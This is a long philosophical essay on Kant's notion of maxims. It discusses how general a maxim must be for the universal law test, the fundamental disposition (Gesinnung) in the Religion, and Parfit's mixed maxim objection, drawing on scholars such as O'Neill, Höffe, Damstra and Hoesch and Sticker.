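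In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant argues that for everyone who acts from inclination, such a chain ends in the general principle of self-love, or one's own happiness, because all principles that rest on the expected pleasure of getting something belong to it. The same man may return an instructive book unread so as not to miss a hunt, leave a fine speech so as not to be late for dinner, and turn away a poor man he usually enjoys helping because he has just enough money left for the theatre. He compares these things only by how much pleasure they will give him and for how long, just as someone who wants gold to spend does not care whether it came from a mountain or from sand.

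If the universal law test applied at this level, the host, the footballer and Weber would all have the same maxim whenever they acted to please themselves. On Kant's account, the coffee, the kick and the lie would then all fail. He argues that a law requiring everyone to pursue his own happiness would set people against one another. He gives the example of King Francis I, who pledged to the Emperor Charles V that he wanted whatever his brother Charles wanted, when both wanted Milan.

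Kant also gives a reason to place the underlying intention at a level below the pursuit of happiness. He says happiness is "only a general name" for the various things that move people, and it determines nothing specific. Each person still has to find out what their happiness consists in, and this changes as their needs change. Since happiness only names a collection of principles, it is not a further principle that guides them.

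The formula "do what I most want" has a further defect if "most want" just means whatever the person ends up choosing. He could then never act against it, so it wouldn't control what he does. Petersen's account, which borrows from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, shows where the formula goes wrong. A man wants to eat a chocolate because it is sweet and wants to leave it because he thinks it is poisoned. He weighs these reasons and decides to leave it. Petersen looks for maxims among the reasons a person weighs, but "what I most want" describes only the result of the weighing.

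A consistent pleasure-seeker is a different case, because "get as much pleasure as possible" is false of many people and could really guide him. These arguments also still allow a move to a slightly more general principle, which causes trouble for O'Neill. If Hartung had left his purse on the table, Weber might simply have taken it. In that case the false promise was one replaceable means among several, as the coffee was for the host. Weber's controlling principle is then to get money by whatever means is safe, and promises are not part of it. Banham explained that on O'Neill's view the maxim includes the means, but the variation test seems to remove them. It would keep the lie in the maxim of a borrower who would lie but never steal, and remove it from the maxim of one who would do either. It would be absurd if that made the second man harder to condemn.

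### Only life rules as maxims

Bittner and another German philosopher, Otfried Höffe, accept the move from specific intentions to more general ones, but they count only life rules as maxims. A life rule is a general principle by which a person orders a whole area of life, such as being honest in business, living modestly or growing rich. On their reading, anything narrower is a rule for applying a maxim or a mere intention, and the universal law test does not apply to it directly. The essay *Kant's Justification of the Role of Maxims in Ethics* (2009) credits Höffe with calling Kant's theory an "ethic of maxims". It points out that Kant's command tells people to act on maxims of a certain kind, not to perform particular actions or act on particular intentions. Höffe concludes that maxims alone are the command's proper object.

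The main evidence is the opening of the *Critique of Practical Reason*, where Kant defines practical principles as propositions that contain a general determination of the will and have several practical rules under them. Such a principle is a maxim when a person regards it as valid only for his own will. Kant's first example is a man who makes it his maxim to let no insult go unavenged. He can see that his maxim is not a practical law, and that as a rule for every rational being it would conflict with itself.

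Kant doesn't explain the conflict. One plausible explanation is that people take revenge to settle a score, but the target of the revenge will take it as a new insult. If everyone avenged every insult, no score would stay settled. The example fits the life-rule reading. A man can avenge himself with a duel, a lawsuit or a cold shoulder, depending on who has insulted him and where. A different rule will suit each case, but his resolve not to let insults pass stays the same. The footballer's kick would fall under this resolve as one way of dealing with a fan within reach.

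The reading rules out tailored maxims, since nobody organizes an area of life around Hartung and the twelfth of May. But it works only if the agent has a life rule. If the footballer would also sue a journalist who insulted him, or stop speaking to a rude neighbour, he may have the maxim in Kant's example. If he only lashes out in stadiums when he is already angry, he has no life rule about insults, and on this reading he kicked the fan without any maxim. The universal law test would then have nothing to apply to, and impulsive people would escape it.

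One response is to accept that people often act without maxims. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Michael Albrecht regards having a maxim as an achievement, in which a person consciously resolves to follow a general principle in his own conduct. The reviewer recommends Albrecht's essay but warns that his position has several problems, one of which comes from Kant's texts. Mandle quotes a lecture from the early 1790s in which Kant says that a human being "acts always according to maxims", and a passage in the *Religion* where he says that an incentive can move the will only if the person has taken it up into a maxim. Mandle grants that other passages treat acting on maxims as a strength of character to strive for. But a reading on which the footballer has no maxim is hard to reconcile with the lecture.

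### Dinner on Mondays

Jens Timmermann, a Kant scholar, objects to the life-rule reading with the example of a person whose maxim is to dine at a friend's house at seven o'clock on Mondays. If everyone did this, nobody would be at home to serve dinner. The maxim fails by a contradiction in conception, yet dining at a friend's house on a Monday is not wrong.

Defenders of life rules can reply that a plan about Mondays is too narrow to be a maxim and is only an intention, which does not have to pass the test. Timmermann thinks this is partly right but objects that an ad hoc reclassification cannot explain why maxims matter. The reply conveniently avoids an embarrassing verdict. Nobody would be tempted to reclassify a plan to cheat a friend at cards on Mondays, although it is just as narrow.

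The variation test gives a better answer. If the friend were busy on Mondays, most diners would come on Tuesday, and if his kitchen were out of use, they would invite him to their own homes. The day and the place are specific intentions, and the underlying one is to share meals with friends, which everyone can do. We ask the same questions about every act before we know whether it passes, so the test is not ad hoc. Some diners would still fail. Someone might be willing to change the day but never to cook for anyone. His principle is to eat at other people's homes without ever hosting. If everyone followed it, there would be no dinners to go to. His failure seems deserved, because he is sponging off his friends.

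Timmermann is partly right, presumably because maxims are more general than many of the plans people make. But a maxim's generality has to come from what guides the diner. A theory that sets a minimum level of generality in advance will exclude some narrow principles that people really act on.

### The deposit and the rule Kant tests

Kant's deposit example gives the life-rule reading some support, but it also shows what the reading leaves out. Kant supposes that he has made it his maxim "to increase my fortune by every safe means". He holds a deposit whose owner has died and left no record of it, which he says is just the case for this maxim. To find out whether the maxim could be a universal law, he applies it to the case and asks whether he could give a law that everyone may deny a deposit when no one can prove it was made. He answers that such a law would destroy itself.

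Kant thus starts with a maxim about wealth in general but tries to universalise a law about deposits that no one can prove were made. Höffe emphasises the maxim. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* article, he identifies it with avarice and claims that Kant is not concerned with specific means or rules at all. He then looks for the contradiction in the maxim itself, which he restates as recognising something as another person's property while denying that it is theirs.

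The reviewer finds two faults with this. If the maxim already contradicts itself, there is no reason to universalise it, as Kant tells people to do. A greedy man is also unlikely to have the maxim Höffe gives him. Like many thieves, he is more likely to have told himself that the money belongs to someone else only by society's arbitrary rules. The reviewer prefers the usual Kantian answer to Hegel, that the man's plan conflicts with a world where his maxim is a universal law.

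To get that conflict, Kant had to move from the general maxim to a more specific rule. "Everyone increases his wealth by every safe means" does not by itself describe a world in which any particular thing has become impossible. One has to add what counts as a safe means in some situation, as the rule about deposits without proof does. When that rule fails, so does the general maxim, because a man who will use *every* safe means is committed to using this one. The argument does not apply to a merchant whose maxim is to grow rich by honest trade, because he has no such commitment.

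The general maxim determines which details belong in the narrower rule, namely those that made the agent's principle apply to the situation as he saw it. Kant can move down from wealth to unrecorded deposits because the owner's death and the missing record make the deposit a safe opportunity, which is why he calls it just the case for his maxim. The date does not make it any safer, so it does not belong in the rule. Kant's move therefore does not allow Weber to move further down to his dream and his hidden coins. To pick out the right details, a person needs to know what the agent was after, but needs no prior view about which features matter morally.

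This also solves the problem of the man who would as soon have stolen Hartung's purse. His underlying principle is to get money by any safe means, and promises are not part of it. But it applied to Hartung that morning because Hartung would lend on a promise and could not tell that the promise was false. In that situation, the principle yields the rule of making a false promise when one needs money and will be believed. This rule fails as it did before, so having fewer scruples than other liars does not help him. Kant's procedure does not solve the case of the man who refuses to help one immigrant group, though, because the narrow detail is already part of his general principle.

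### Other readings of "maxim"

Robert Gressis reviews eight positions, including Bittner and Höffe's, in a two-part survey. The first part covers five established readings. According to the summary on PhilArchive, it begins with Rüdiger Bubner, who thinks that Kant used "maxim" in its ordinary sense of a short, memorable precept of morality or prudence. "Honesty is the best policy" would be one. Such precepts are suitably general, but many people who act on a principle have never put it into a saying, and the footballer probably has not.

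Gressis (2010), in *Recent work on Kantian maxims II*, discusses three newer readings. One is Richard McCarty's, which follows the tradition of Christian Wolff, the leading German philosopher of the generation before Kant, in treating maxims as the major premises of practical syllogisms. The footballer's major premise might be that he hurts people who insult him, his minor premise that this man has just insulted him, and the conclusion is the kick. The tailored maxim combines the two premises, whereas the syllogism puts the date, the seat and the fan's name in the minor premise. McCarty's reading also implies that nobody acts without a maxim, since a practical syllogism needs a major premise.

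The syllogism does not settle at what level the underlying intention lies. The footballer's major premise can itself be the conclusion of a higher syllogism, in which he does whatever saves face and believes that hurting people who insult him saves face. In a passage from the *Critique of Pure Reason* that Mandle quotes, Kant says that reason seeks the condition of each condition in this way for as long as it can.

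Maria Schwartz's reading of maxims relies on Kant's distinction between maxims and rules and on his concept of happiness. Gressis thinks that her reading makes sense of almost everything Kant says about maxims, but he worries that it may make action too rare. People who fill a kettle or lock a door without thinking would count as behaving from habit, rather than acting at all, far more often than seems plausible.

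Timmermann, whose example of Monday dinners counted against life rules, holds that Kant uses the word "maxim" in more than one sense. Gressis agrees that only a view like this can make sense of all the texts. The evidence does look mixed, since Kant's example of a resolve to avenge every insult resembles a life rule, in his lecture he attributes maxims to everyone who acts, and in the passages on character he describes maxims as something a person has to achieve. If Gressis is right, studying the word will not show at what level to apply the universal law test, and Kantians have to decide this by considering what the test is for.

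They can do so without picking a single level for everyone. A summary of the essay *Acting for a Reason* defends the idea that people deliberate with a hierarchy of maxims, in which the higher ones express their interests, preferences and life plans. On this view, the host's wish to make her visitor welcome and her wish to keep her house can both be maxims, and she can test either. Kant himself thought the hierarchy ended in one highest maxim.

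*Individual Maxim Tokens, not Abstract Maxim Types* adds a restriction on moving from a specific maxim to a more general one. The paper argues that the test applies to the maxim an individual agent has adopted, and it rejects first classing that maxim under a general kind and then testing the kind. If someone resolves to make a lying promise to get a car, we should not begin by classing this under "lying promises in general", because nobody need have adopted that as a principle. A more general principle is relevant only if it guided the agent, and two people who do the same thing may be guided by different general principles.

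Suppose one man denies an unrecorded deposit because he takes whatever he safely can. Another, who has never before kept money that was not his, denies one because his daughter is ill and he cannot pay the doctor. By the variation test, the more general intention behind the first man's act is avarice, and the one behind the second's is care for a child. Yet each also acts on a rule about unrecorded deposits. The second man's rule is narrower, because he would deny a deposit only in an emergency like this one. But depositors cannot foresee whose child will fall ill. If everyone followed his rule, depositors would ask everyone for a receipt, and neither man would have an unrecorded deposit to keep.

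## Kant's fundamental disposition

The greedy man and the worried father who deny having received unrecorded deposits act on different maxims, but each lets something he cares about override what he owes. Kant thought that every person has one highest maxim that settles such conflicts. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793) he calls it the person's *Gesinnung*, or fundamental disposition, and defines it as the first ground on which a person adopts all other maxims. If we should always look for a more general intention behind the one we find, the search would end with this disposition, and perhaps the universal law test should test it.

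Kant argues for such a disposition in a discussion of original sin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Philosophy of Religion* (2004) explains that he wanted to learn how much of the Christian doctrine agrees with a religion based on reason alone. One of his questions was how a moral condition can be innate while the person remains responsible for it.

### The argument for a first ground

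The argument has seven steps.

1. A person is evil because of his maxims. His unlawful acts matter as evidence of them.
2. A desire can move a free will only if the person has taken it up into a maxim. Commentators call this the incorporation thesis.
3. The person must have adopted the maxim freely, or nobody could hold him responsible for it.
4. There is some ground for his adopting this maxim and not its opposite. If that ground were a natural impulse, natural causes would determine how he used his freedom, and it would not be freedom.
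5. The ground must therefore be a rule that the will makes for its own use of freedom, and such a rule is another maxim.
6. The person must have adopted that maxim freely too, so the same reasoning applies to it.
7. The series rests on a first ground, a single maxim that applies to the whole use of freedom. The person adopted it freely, but nobody can explain why, because the explanation would have to cite yet another maxim.

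Under the second step, the footballer cannot blame his temper. Anger gave him an incentive to kick the fan, but he acted on it only because he had made it his rule to act on such anger.

The last step does not follow from the others. In a footnote, Kant says that the search for grounds leads back endlessly, and an endless series has no first member. Even if every series of maxims ended, they might not all end in the same maxim, just as every child has a mother but not all children have the same one. Kant also seems to exempt the first maxim from the demand for a ground, even though that demand produced the series.

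The argument is more convincing as a claim about what would count as an answer. If we ask why saving face should matter more to the footballer than another man's ribs, citing a further desire doesn't help, because we can ask the same question about that desire. To answer, we have to say how his desires rank against his duties, and one ranking could answer the question for all his desires. Hattori, in *Inconsistency in Kant's Conception of a Maxim*, similarly describes the disposition as including a commitment to a second-order proposition that is supposed to justify all the agent's other maxims. The series can naturally stop there, but this does not prove that everyone has settled on one ranking.

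### Ranking the moral law and self-love

Kant holds that every human being has two incentives, the moral law and self-love. Even the most wicked person does not reject the law's authority, and even the best person still wants to be happy. Since both take both incentives into their maxims, they differ in which incentive they make the condition of the other. Damstra (2023), in *The Change of Heart, Moral Character and Moral Reform*, states the two possible maxims. The good maxim is to act on self-love only when doing so violates no duty, while the evil maxim treats self-love as sufficient reason to act even against a duty.

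Kant considers and rejects two other possible sources of evil. One is natural desires, which he rejects because people did not give themselves these desires and are not to blame for having them. The other is a reason that rejects the moral law altogether, which only a devil would have. Weber may therefore value honesty, dislike lying to Hartung and wish he could get the money some other way. On Kant's account he is still evil, because he is honest only on the condition that honesty does not require him to give up too much.

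The ranking of duty and happiness can guide a person in a way that the pursuit of happiness could not, because that pursuit determines nothing specific. He can decide that duty will give way to his happiness, or the reverse, before he has worked out what would make him happy.

The father who denies a deposit for his daughter's sake has let something other than duty override duty, whether or not we call his love for her a form of self-love. That label may seem unfair, and I think Kant could drop it here without losing the ranking of incentives. Kant counts sympathy among the incentives other than the law, and says such an incentive leads to lawful conduct only by accident, since it could just as well lead to unlawful conduct. Damstra identifies the claim that morality and self-love are the only two incentives as one of the two assumptions that Kant's argument mostly depends on.

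### Why there is no middle position

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant*, Kant opposes Rousseau's more lenient view of human nature and holds that people are either wholly good or wholly evil, depending on whether the moral law governs their choice of all other maxims. Kant therefore has to rule out both a neutral disposition and a mixed one.

He argues against neutrality with some simple arithmetic. Let *a* stand for moral goodness. A lack of goodness could then be 0, a mere absence, or −*a*, a positive opposition to the good. If the moral law had no pull on people, someone who failed to follow it might simply be at 0. But it does pull on them, with a force of *a*, so a will that does not follow it must contain something that cancels this force:

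*a* + (−*a*) = 0.

A person who is unmoved by the moral law has set some other incentive against it, just as a cart that does not move when a horse pulls it must have something holding it back.

Kant argues that a disposition cannot be mixed because the moral law is one and applies universally, so adopting it means adopting it for every case. Suppose a man puts duty first in business but not at home. His maxim would be universal, because it contains the law, and also particular, because it covers only business. Damstra interprets this as a contradiction between two maxims that nobody could rationally hold together. But people often have inconsistent principles, so the contradiction does not show that nobody has a mixed disposition.

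The argument is stronger if it is about what an unconditional commitment is. If the man puts duty first only in business, then something other than duty decides where duty comes first, so he has made the law conditional. Similarly, someone who drinks only at weddings is not a teetotaller. On this reading Kant is right that there is no middle position, but "evil" then covers both a swindler and a father who would break his word only to save his child. Kant accepts this. He quotes the saying that every man has his price, and concludes that if it is true, nobody is righteous. He also thinks all human beings, even the best, begin with the evil ranking.

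### The grades of evil

Within this broad category, Kant distinguishes frailty, impurity and wickedness, which he also calls perversity. Suppose three men each hold a deposit that nobody else knows about.

- The frail man has resolved to return it because he owes it, but when a creditor comes to the door he uses the money to pay him. He had taken the law into his maxim, but when the time came it was weaker than his inclination.
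- The impure man returns it and means to do his duty, but he would not have done so without the added thought of the heirs' gratitude.
- The perverse man returns it because the sum is small and his good name is worth more to him. He has put self-love first, and would have kept a larger sum.

Perversity is the worst of the three grades of evil, yet the perverse man gives the money back, while the frail man breaks the law. The grades describe how corrupt a person's motives are, and his conduct may not show this. Kant considers the guilt unintentional in frailty and impurity but deliberate in perversity. Even so, a perverse man does not pursue evil because it is evil. He is more likely to have an untroubled conscience, because his acts have done no harm and he never asks whether he was merely lucky not to be tempted further.

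The grades are hard to reconcile with the claim that there are only two dispositions. The frail man's resolution sounds like the good maxim, yet Kant lists frailty as a degree of the propensity to evil. Damstra holds that even one intentional violation of duty shows a person has an evil disposition at that time. He acknowledges that most commentators prefer a more moderate view, on which someone with a good disposition may still do wrong. Supporters of that view can cite the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where Kant says that weakness can coexist with even the best will.

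### Attitude or conviction

Scholars also disagree about what kind of thing a *Gesinnung* is. English has no exact equivalent, and "disposition", "attitude" and "conviction" have different meanings. A person can have an attitude without ever having thought about it, while a conviction is something he holds to be true or right.

The history of the word *Gesinnung* supports both. Krouglov (2024), in *Der Begriff der Gesinnung bei Kant*, traces it partly to Luther's Bible, which tells Christians to be "gesinnet" as Christ was, where the Latin Bible has a verb of feeling and the Greek has a verb of thinking. Alexander Baumgarten, whose *Metaphysics* Kant used as a textbook for decades, used "maxims" to mean the major premises of practical syllogisms and explained the term in German as a person's usual *Gesinnungen*.

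Kant's use of *Gesinnung* (disposition) also changed. Krouglov shows that in the *Groundwork* Kant speaks of *Gesinnungen* in the plural and identifies them with maxims of the will. In the *Religion* he first develops the idea of a single "maxim of maxims", which nobody can know directly and which appears in a person's acts. So a passage about somebody's dispositions may concern ordinary principles rather than the highest maxim.

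In the *Religion*, at least, the disposition is a maxim that the person has adopted, so it has to be more than a feeling. That favours the translation "conviction", as long as the word does not imply that the person has consciously formulated the maxim. Damstra calls the disposition a general attitude towards the authority of the moral law, but he also thinks that it can be stated as a maxim, so the two translations are closer than they look. Henry Allison, an American Kant scholar, likewise compares the disposition to a set of principles and denies that people choose it as they might choose a psychological trait.

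### A choice outside time

Kant calls the disposition innate, meaning that we have to suppose it is there before any use of freedom in experience, not that birth causes it. He calls inheritance from Adam and Eve the worst explanation of evil, since nobody is responsible for what his ancestors did. A person must have chosen his own disposition. But earlier causes would determine any choice made in time, so Kant concludes that this choice does not take place in time.

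Damstra discusses two objections to this. Gordon Michalson argues that if the real self is outside time, nothing connects the successive moments of a moral life, and an earlier moral condition cannot be relevant to a present act. Daniel O'Connor thinks Kant treats two incompatible ideas as one. One is Sartre's fundamental project, which a person can abandon at any moment, and the other is Aristotle's idea of a stable character that grows through education and practice.

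Julia Peters avoids the timeless choice by arguing that people build up a good disposition through a series of dutiful decisions. On her view, there is no fact about whether someone is good or evil until his life is complete, and even God could not know it before then. This makes better sense of moral effort than a timeless choice does. But Damstra objects that a disposition that exists only at the end of a life comes too late to ground what the person did during it. Peters's view also conflicts with Kant's claim that everyone is already either good or evil.

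Damstra keeps the timeless choice and argues that it need not conflict with gradual improvement, because a choice outside time cannot be sudden. This is a fair reply, but a choice outside time cannot come after another choice either. Paul Guyer, whom Damstra cites with approval, says that a reformed person has made two choices, first an evil one and then a good one. If neither happened in time, it is hard to see what makes the good one later, and a man who reformed would have made the same two choices as a man who went bad.

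### How a disposition can be reformed

Kant nevertheless insists that people can reform, because they have a duty to become better and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this argument justifies believing that a change of heart is possible, but does not settle whether it needs God's help. Kant admits that he cannot explain how a bad person could become good. But he points out that it is just as hard to understand how people with an original predisposition to good became evil, which evidently happened. This comparison shows only that a change we cannot explain may still be possible.

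Moral reform requires a revolution in a person's way of thinking and a gradual change in his habits and feelings. A liar who becomes honest for the sake of his reputation, or a drinker who becomes temperate for his health, has improved his conduct without a change of heart. A change of heart requires him to rank duty above self-love, and he cannot do this by degrees because one must rank above the other. Even after he does, his old inclinations will conflict with the new ranking, and overcoming them takes a lifetime.

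Kant seems to give two answers to the question of when a person becomes good, either when he adopts the good maxim or only through endless effort. Damstra resolves this by distinguishing a good disposition from a good human being. A person has a good disposition if he puts duty first, but he is a good human being only if his later conduct rests on that disposition. Kant says that God can see this endless progress as a single whole, while people see only the struggle.

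Damstra also says that reform in ordinary life begins with a commitment to morality, which Kant compares to a rebirth and to a solemn vow that a person makes to himself and does not forget. Without this commitment, he would fight his vices one at a time without addressing their common root. He must then practise. Kant thinks that helping people often leads one to love them, and he advises against avoiding sickrooms and debtors' prisons to spare oneself painful feelings. Such practice makes it easier to do one's duty next time. This partly answers O'Connor, since it gives education and habit a role in reform. Practice cannot guarantee that the person will stay good, because Kant thinks he always remains free to choose evil again. The vow is also different from the timeless choice, and a person can make it sincerely without having become good.

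### Testing the disposition

If the universal law test applied to the fundamental disposition, only two maxims would ever need testing, one good and one evil. The good maxim is to act on self-love only within the limits of duty. A world in which everyone acts on this maxim involves no contradiction, and a rational agent could will such a world. But we cannot say whether people in that world make false promises until we know whether false promises violate a duty. We were supposed to use the universal law test to find that out, and the good maxim presupposes the answer.

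If the evil maxim were a universal law, everyone would put self-love before duty. Such a world is conceivable, since Kant believes that all human beings start out with this ranking, so the maxim passes the test for a contradiction in conception. It probably fails the test for a contradiction in the will, because a person who depends on others cannot consistently will that they abandon their duties to him whenever it suits them. But this verdict would apply to everything an evil person does, including returning a deposit and making a visitor a cup of coffee.

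The table shows how the two dispositions are related to conduct.

| Disposition | Duty and self-love favour the same act | Duty and self-love conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Good: duty comes first | Lawful act | Lawful act, unless the person is mistaken or, on the moderate view, weak |
| Evil: self-love comes first | Lawful act | Unlawful act once the temptation is strong enough |

Kant says that an evil disposition is compatible with lawful acts. He holds that a person of good morals and a morally good person need not differ in conduct. The first obeys the letter of the law, while the second also obeys its spirit, because the law alone is enough to motivate him. An evil man who never meets a strong temptation could behave impeccably all his life.

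Whether a good disposition is compatible with wrong acts is more controversial. On the moderate view, the frail man who spends the deposit may have a good disposition. Damstra would disagree, because the man knows he is doing wrong. But even on Damstra's strict view, a person with a good disposition can do something wrong by mistake, because the view concerns intentional violations and Kant accepts that people can be mistaken about whether something is a duty. For example, someone who sincerely puts duty first might keep a deposit because he wrongly believes that the debt lapsed when the owner died.

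So the same disposition can lead to right and wrong acts, and either disposition can lead to the same right act. Knowing a person's disposition would tell us whether he is good or evil, but not which of his acts are permissible. Kant separates these questions in lectures on natural law that Krouglov quotes, where he says that ethics takes dispositions into account when considering actions and law does not. A court can find that Weber deceived Hartung without first deciding whether Weber is evil.

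O'Neill's underlying intention lies at a lower level than the fundamental disposition. Kant mentions three levels near the beginning of the *Religion*, when he asks how we could judge that someone is evil. We would have to infer an evil maxim from the person's acts, and then infer from that maxim a common ground of all his evil maxims. The underlying intention corresponds to the maxim in the middle. Examples include making a visitor welcome, borrowing on false promises and avenging insults. One person can have several such maxims, and can give one up quickly, while his disposition stays the same.

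Readers may confuse underlying intentions with the fundamental disposition because both seem to concern character. According to *Kant's Virtue Ethics*, O'Neill introduced into recent debate the reading of Kant's ethics as a theory of virtue and not of rules. Gressis, whom Damstra quotes, objects that if underlying intentions make up a person's character, it is surprising that they can be short-term and that people can change them whenever they want. This objection is much weaker if character in the strict sense depends on the disposition. The host's intention to make her visitor welcome can then last for one afternoon without her character changing when the visitor leaves.

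A person with a good disposition has resolved to put duty first, but he still needs the universal law test to find out what his duties are. If his daughter falls ill while he is holding an unrecorded deposit, he cannot tell from his resolution alone whether he may deny having the deposit and use it to pay the doctor. He has to test the maxim of denying deposits in an emergency.

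## What a verdict on the maxim says about the act

If the father with the sick daughter finds that his maxim of denying deposits in an emergency fails, he will conclude that he must not deny this one. But the universal law test applies to maxims, and denying a deposit is an act, which different people can do on different maxims. Kantians therefore have to explain how a verdict on a maxim becomes a verdict on an act. This gets harder as the maxim gets more general, because a maxim such as growing rich by every safe means covers honest acts as well as dishonest ones.

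### The honest shopkeeper

In *Consistency in Action*, O'Neill argues that right and wrong concern the outward features of acts, while the test applies to the principles behind them. The first distinction the test can draw is therefore between acts that have moral worth, Kant's term for the special merit of acting from duty, and acts that lack it. Baron challenges this claim in the essay collection *Reading Onora O'Neill* (2013), using Kant's example of a merchant who charges everyone the same price.

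As Baron states it, the shopkeeper's maxim is to treat all his customers honestly, even those he could get away with cheating, so as not to harm his reputation. Everyone could act on this maxim, because shopkeepers would still have reputations and honest dealing would still protect them. The maxim passes the test, but the shopkeeper does not act from duty, so his honesty has no moral worth.

O'Neill might reply by widening the idea of acting from duty. Baron distinguishes duty as a primary motive, when someone does a thing because morality requires it, from duty as a secondary motive, when she has another reason but her commitment to morality limits what she will do for that reason. Baron thinks this commitment matters most, and wishes Kant had made moral worth depend on it. But Kant ties moral worth to the primary motive in the *Groundwork*, almost the only work in which he discusses the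 moral worth of single acts. Even the wider idea would not support O'Neill's claim, because a maxim about reputation can pass the test whether or not the shopkeeper is committed to morality.

In a note, Baron considers a weaker reading, on which passing the test shows only that an act is not morally unworthy. The passage she quotes partly supports this reading, because O'Neill adds that acting on a maxim that passes will not violate a duty. But an act that violates no duty is a permissible one, and Baron asks why the test should reveal moral worth more readily than permissibility. Permissibility need not depend only on an act's outward features. She recalls Mill's discussion of a man who saves someone from drowning, where it matters what he is saving the other person for.

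Baron is right about the maxim she states, but the shopkeeper's underlying intention may be different. Suppose he would cheat any customer whom nobody would believe. By the variation test, his honesty is then only a means, and his principle is to make as much money as he safely can, which fails the universal law test. O'Neill could say that this is why his fair prices lack moral worth. That reply does not save her general claim, because another shopkeeper may want to grow rich by honest trade alone, and his maxim passes although he also aims at money. It also creates a new difficulty, because if the first shopkeeper acts on a maxim that fails, Kant's principle seems to forbid him to charge a child the fair price.

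### Parfit's egoist

The philosopher Derek Parfit raises this difficulty in *On What Matters* (2011). He calls a maxim mixed if people can act on it both rightly and wrongly. In *Parfit’s Mixed Maxim Objection against the Formula of Universal Law Reconsidered* (2021), Hoesch and Sticker distinguish three versions of his objection. The version Parfit uses most often concerns an egoist and has five premises.

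1. An act is wrong if the agent does it on a maxim that he could not will as a universal law.
2. The egoist has one maxim, which is to do whatever would be best for himself.
3. He could not rationally will that everyone act on this maxim.
4. He pays a debt because paying is best for him, and so acts on this maxim.
5. Paying the debt is not wrong.

The first four premises imply that paying the debt is wrong, which contradicts the fifth. Parfit concludes that Kantians should stop testing policies like the egoist's and ask instead whether everyone could rationally will a principle that permits acts of the kind in question. He says that in giving up the concept of a maxim, "we are not losing anything worth keeping".

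Samuel Kahn's thesis in *Individual Maxim Tokens, not Abstract Maxim Types* suggests a way to resist the second premise. If the test applies only to the maxim an individual has adopted, we cannot class a man as an egoist merely because he pays one debt to protect his credit. He never adopted egoism, so the fact that egoism fails the test does not count against his payment. But this does not help with Parfit's egoist, who has adopted the general maxim. Testing his own maxim gives the same result as testing egoism in general, so his payment still counts as wrong.

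A more common reply rejects the first premise. Kant's formula is about which maxims people should act on, and this doesn't imply that every act on a bad maxim is wrong. Parfit knew this reply and described it as a distinction between what a person is doing and "his doing of it". The egoist's act of paying a debt is not wrong, but there is something wrong in his doing it as an egoist.

Parfit thought that this still condemned too much. The egoist acts on the same maxim when he puts on warmer clothes or takes medicine, and Parfit could see no sense in which he then acts wrongly. Parfit also imagined a man who jumps into a fast-flowing river to save a child because he hopes for a reward. The risk is so great that he has no duty to jump. It seemed clearly false to Parfit that this man acts wrongly in any sense.

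Hoesch and Sticker think both men act wrongly in a sense. If someone told the egoist, who only has a cold, that a dying person needed all the remaining medicine, he would still take it, given his maxim. The rescuer, whose maxim is to do whatever makes a reward most likely, would have thrown the child into the river himself if that had improved his chances of one. He has to limit his interest in rewards to those he can seek without violating anyone's rights, but he need not give it up, since without it he might let the child drown.

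They also appeal to remorse. An egoist who reforms before he has harmed anyone may still be horrified at what he was prepared to do. Herman makes a similar point against Parfit, using the example of a reformed gangster who regrets the person he was as well as the things he did. This regret is hard to explain with a theory that evaluates only acts.

The remorse does show that maxims are worth judging, but it is less clear that it shows anything wrong with taking the medicine. The reformed egoist can be ashamed of his old policy without regretting every time he put on a coat. The fault lies in the policy, which he had just as much when he wasn't acting on it. Parfit held that a disposition like the egoist's shows only that he would act wrongly in other circumstances, and that seems correct for the coat.

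### From the maxim to the act

But then the egoist still cannot learn from the test whether to pay his debt. Hoesch and Sticker consider this the most serious version of the objection. If people can act both rightly and wrongly on the same maxim, a verdict on the maxim may not show whether the act is right, and people turn to ethics largely to find out what they may do.

A maxim can be mixed because it yields different rules in different situations, as Kant's deposit example showed. Egoism yields a rule to pay a debt when the creditor can enforce it and a rule to deny the debt when there is no record of it. The second rule is enough to condemn the maxim, even though the first is harmless.

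This suggests that the verdict on the act should come from testing the rule. O'Neill says that "ancillary principles" adapt a maxim to the circumstances as the agent sees them. Hoesch and Sticker object that we would then need a way to evaluate these principles, but we could put them through the same test. The egoist's rule of paying enforceable debts passes, since everyone could follow it. So does the rule of jumping in after a child when there may be a reward. The rule of secretly pushing children into rivers and rescuing them for money fails, because parents who knew that everyone followed it would stop rewarding rescuers.

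The verdict on the rule can still be the wrong verdict on the act. Suppose a swindler promptly repays a small loan so that the lender will trust him with a large one, which he means to keep. If everyone repaid small loans for this purpose, prompt repayment would win nobody's trust, so his rule fails. But he owes the small loan and ought to repay it.

O'Neill sometimes seems content to leave a gap between the verdict on a maxim and the verdict on the act. Hoesch and Sticker quote her description of judgments about right acts as "a second and derivative part" of Kant's theory. On this view, right acts are the ones that someone with a morally worthy maxim would do. Hoesch and Sticker object that Kant often says which acts are permissible. They add that when a child is drowning and rescue is easy, we care first that somebody pulls the child out, and only then about that person's maxim.

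Parfit would close the gap by making the maxim a description of the particular act that includes every morally relevant feature of the act and the situation. Hoesch and Sticker reply that a man who rescues a child for money would then have the same maxim as a saint, since both do the same thing in the same situation. That follows only if the description leaves out the man's end, which Kantians usually include. But even a description that included his end would not show whether he would push a child into the water for a reward, since two men can rescue a child for the same reward and differ in what else they would do to get one.

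Hoesch and Sticker prefer Thomas Pogge and Sven Nyholm's proposal that an act is permissible if and only if someone could do it on at least one permissible maxim. The egoist's payment is then permissible, because he could have paid on an honest maxim, but his egoism is still impermissible. The swindler's repayment of the small loan is permissible for the same reason. The proposal is close to O'Neill's derivative judgment, but it applies to every act, whatever the agent's maxim and whether or not anyone knows it.

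The proposal also removes the defence against tailored maxims. O'Neill's answer to Weber was that his dream and hidden coins did not guide what he did. If any maxim on which someone *could* do the act is enough, what guided him no longer matters. Parfit makes this objection with the maxim of stealing the wallet of any woman dressed in white who is eating strawberries while reading the last page of Spinoza's *Ethics*. A thief could will this as a universal law without much risk to himself. Every theft has some equally rare description, so every theft would be permissible.

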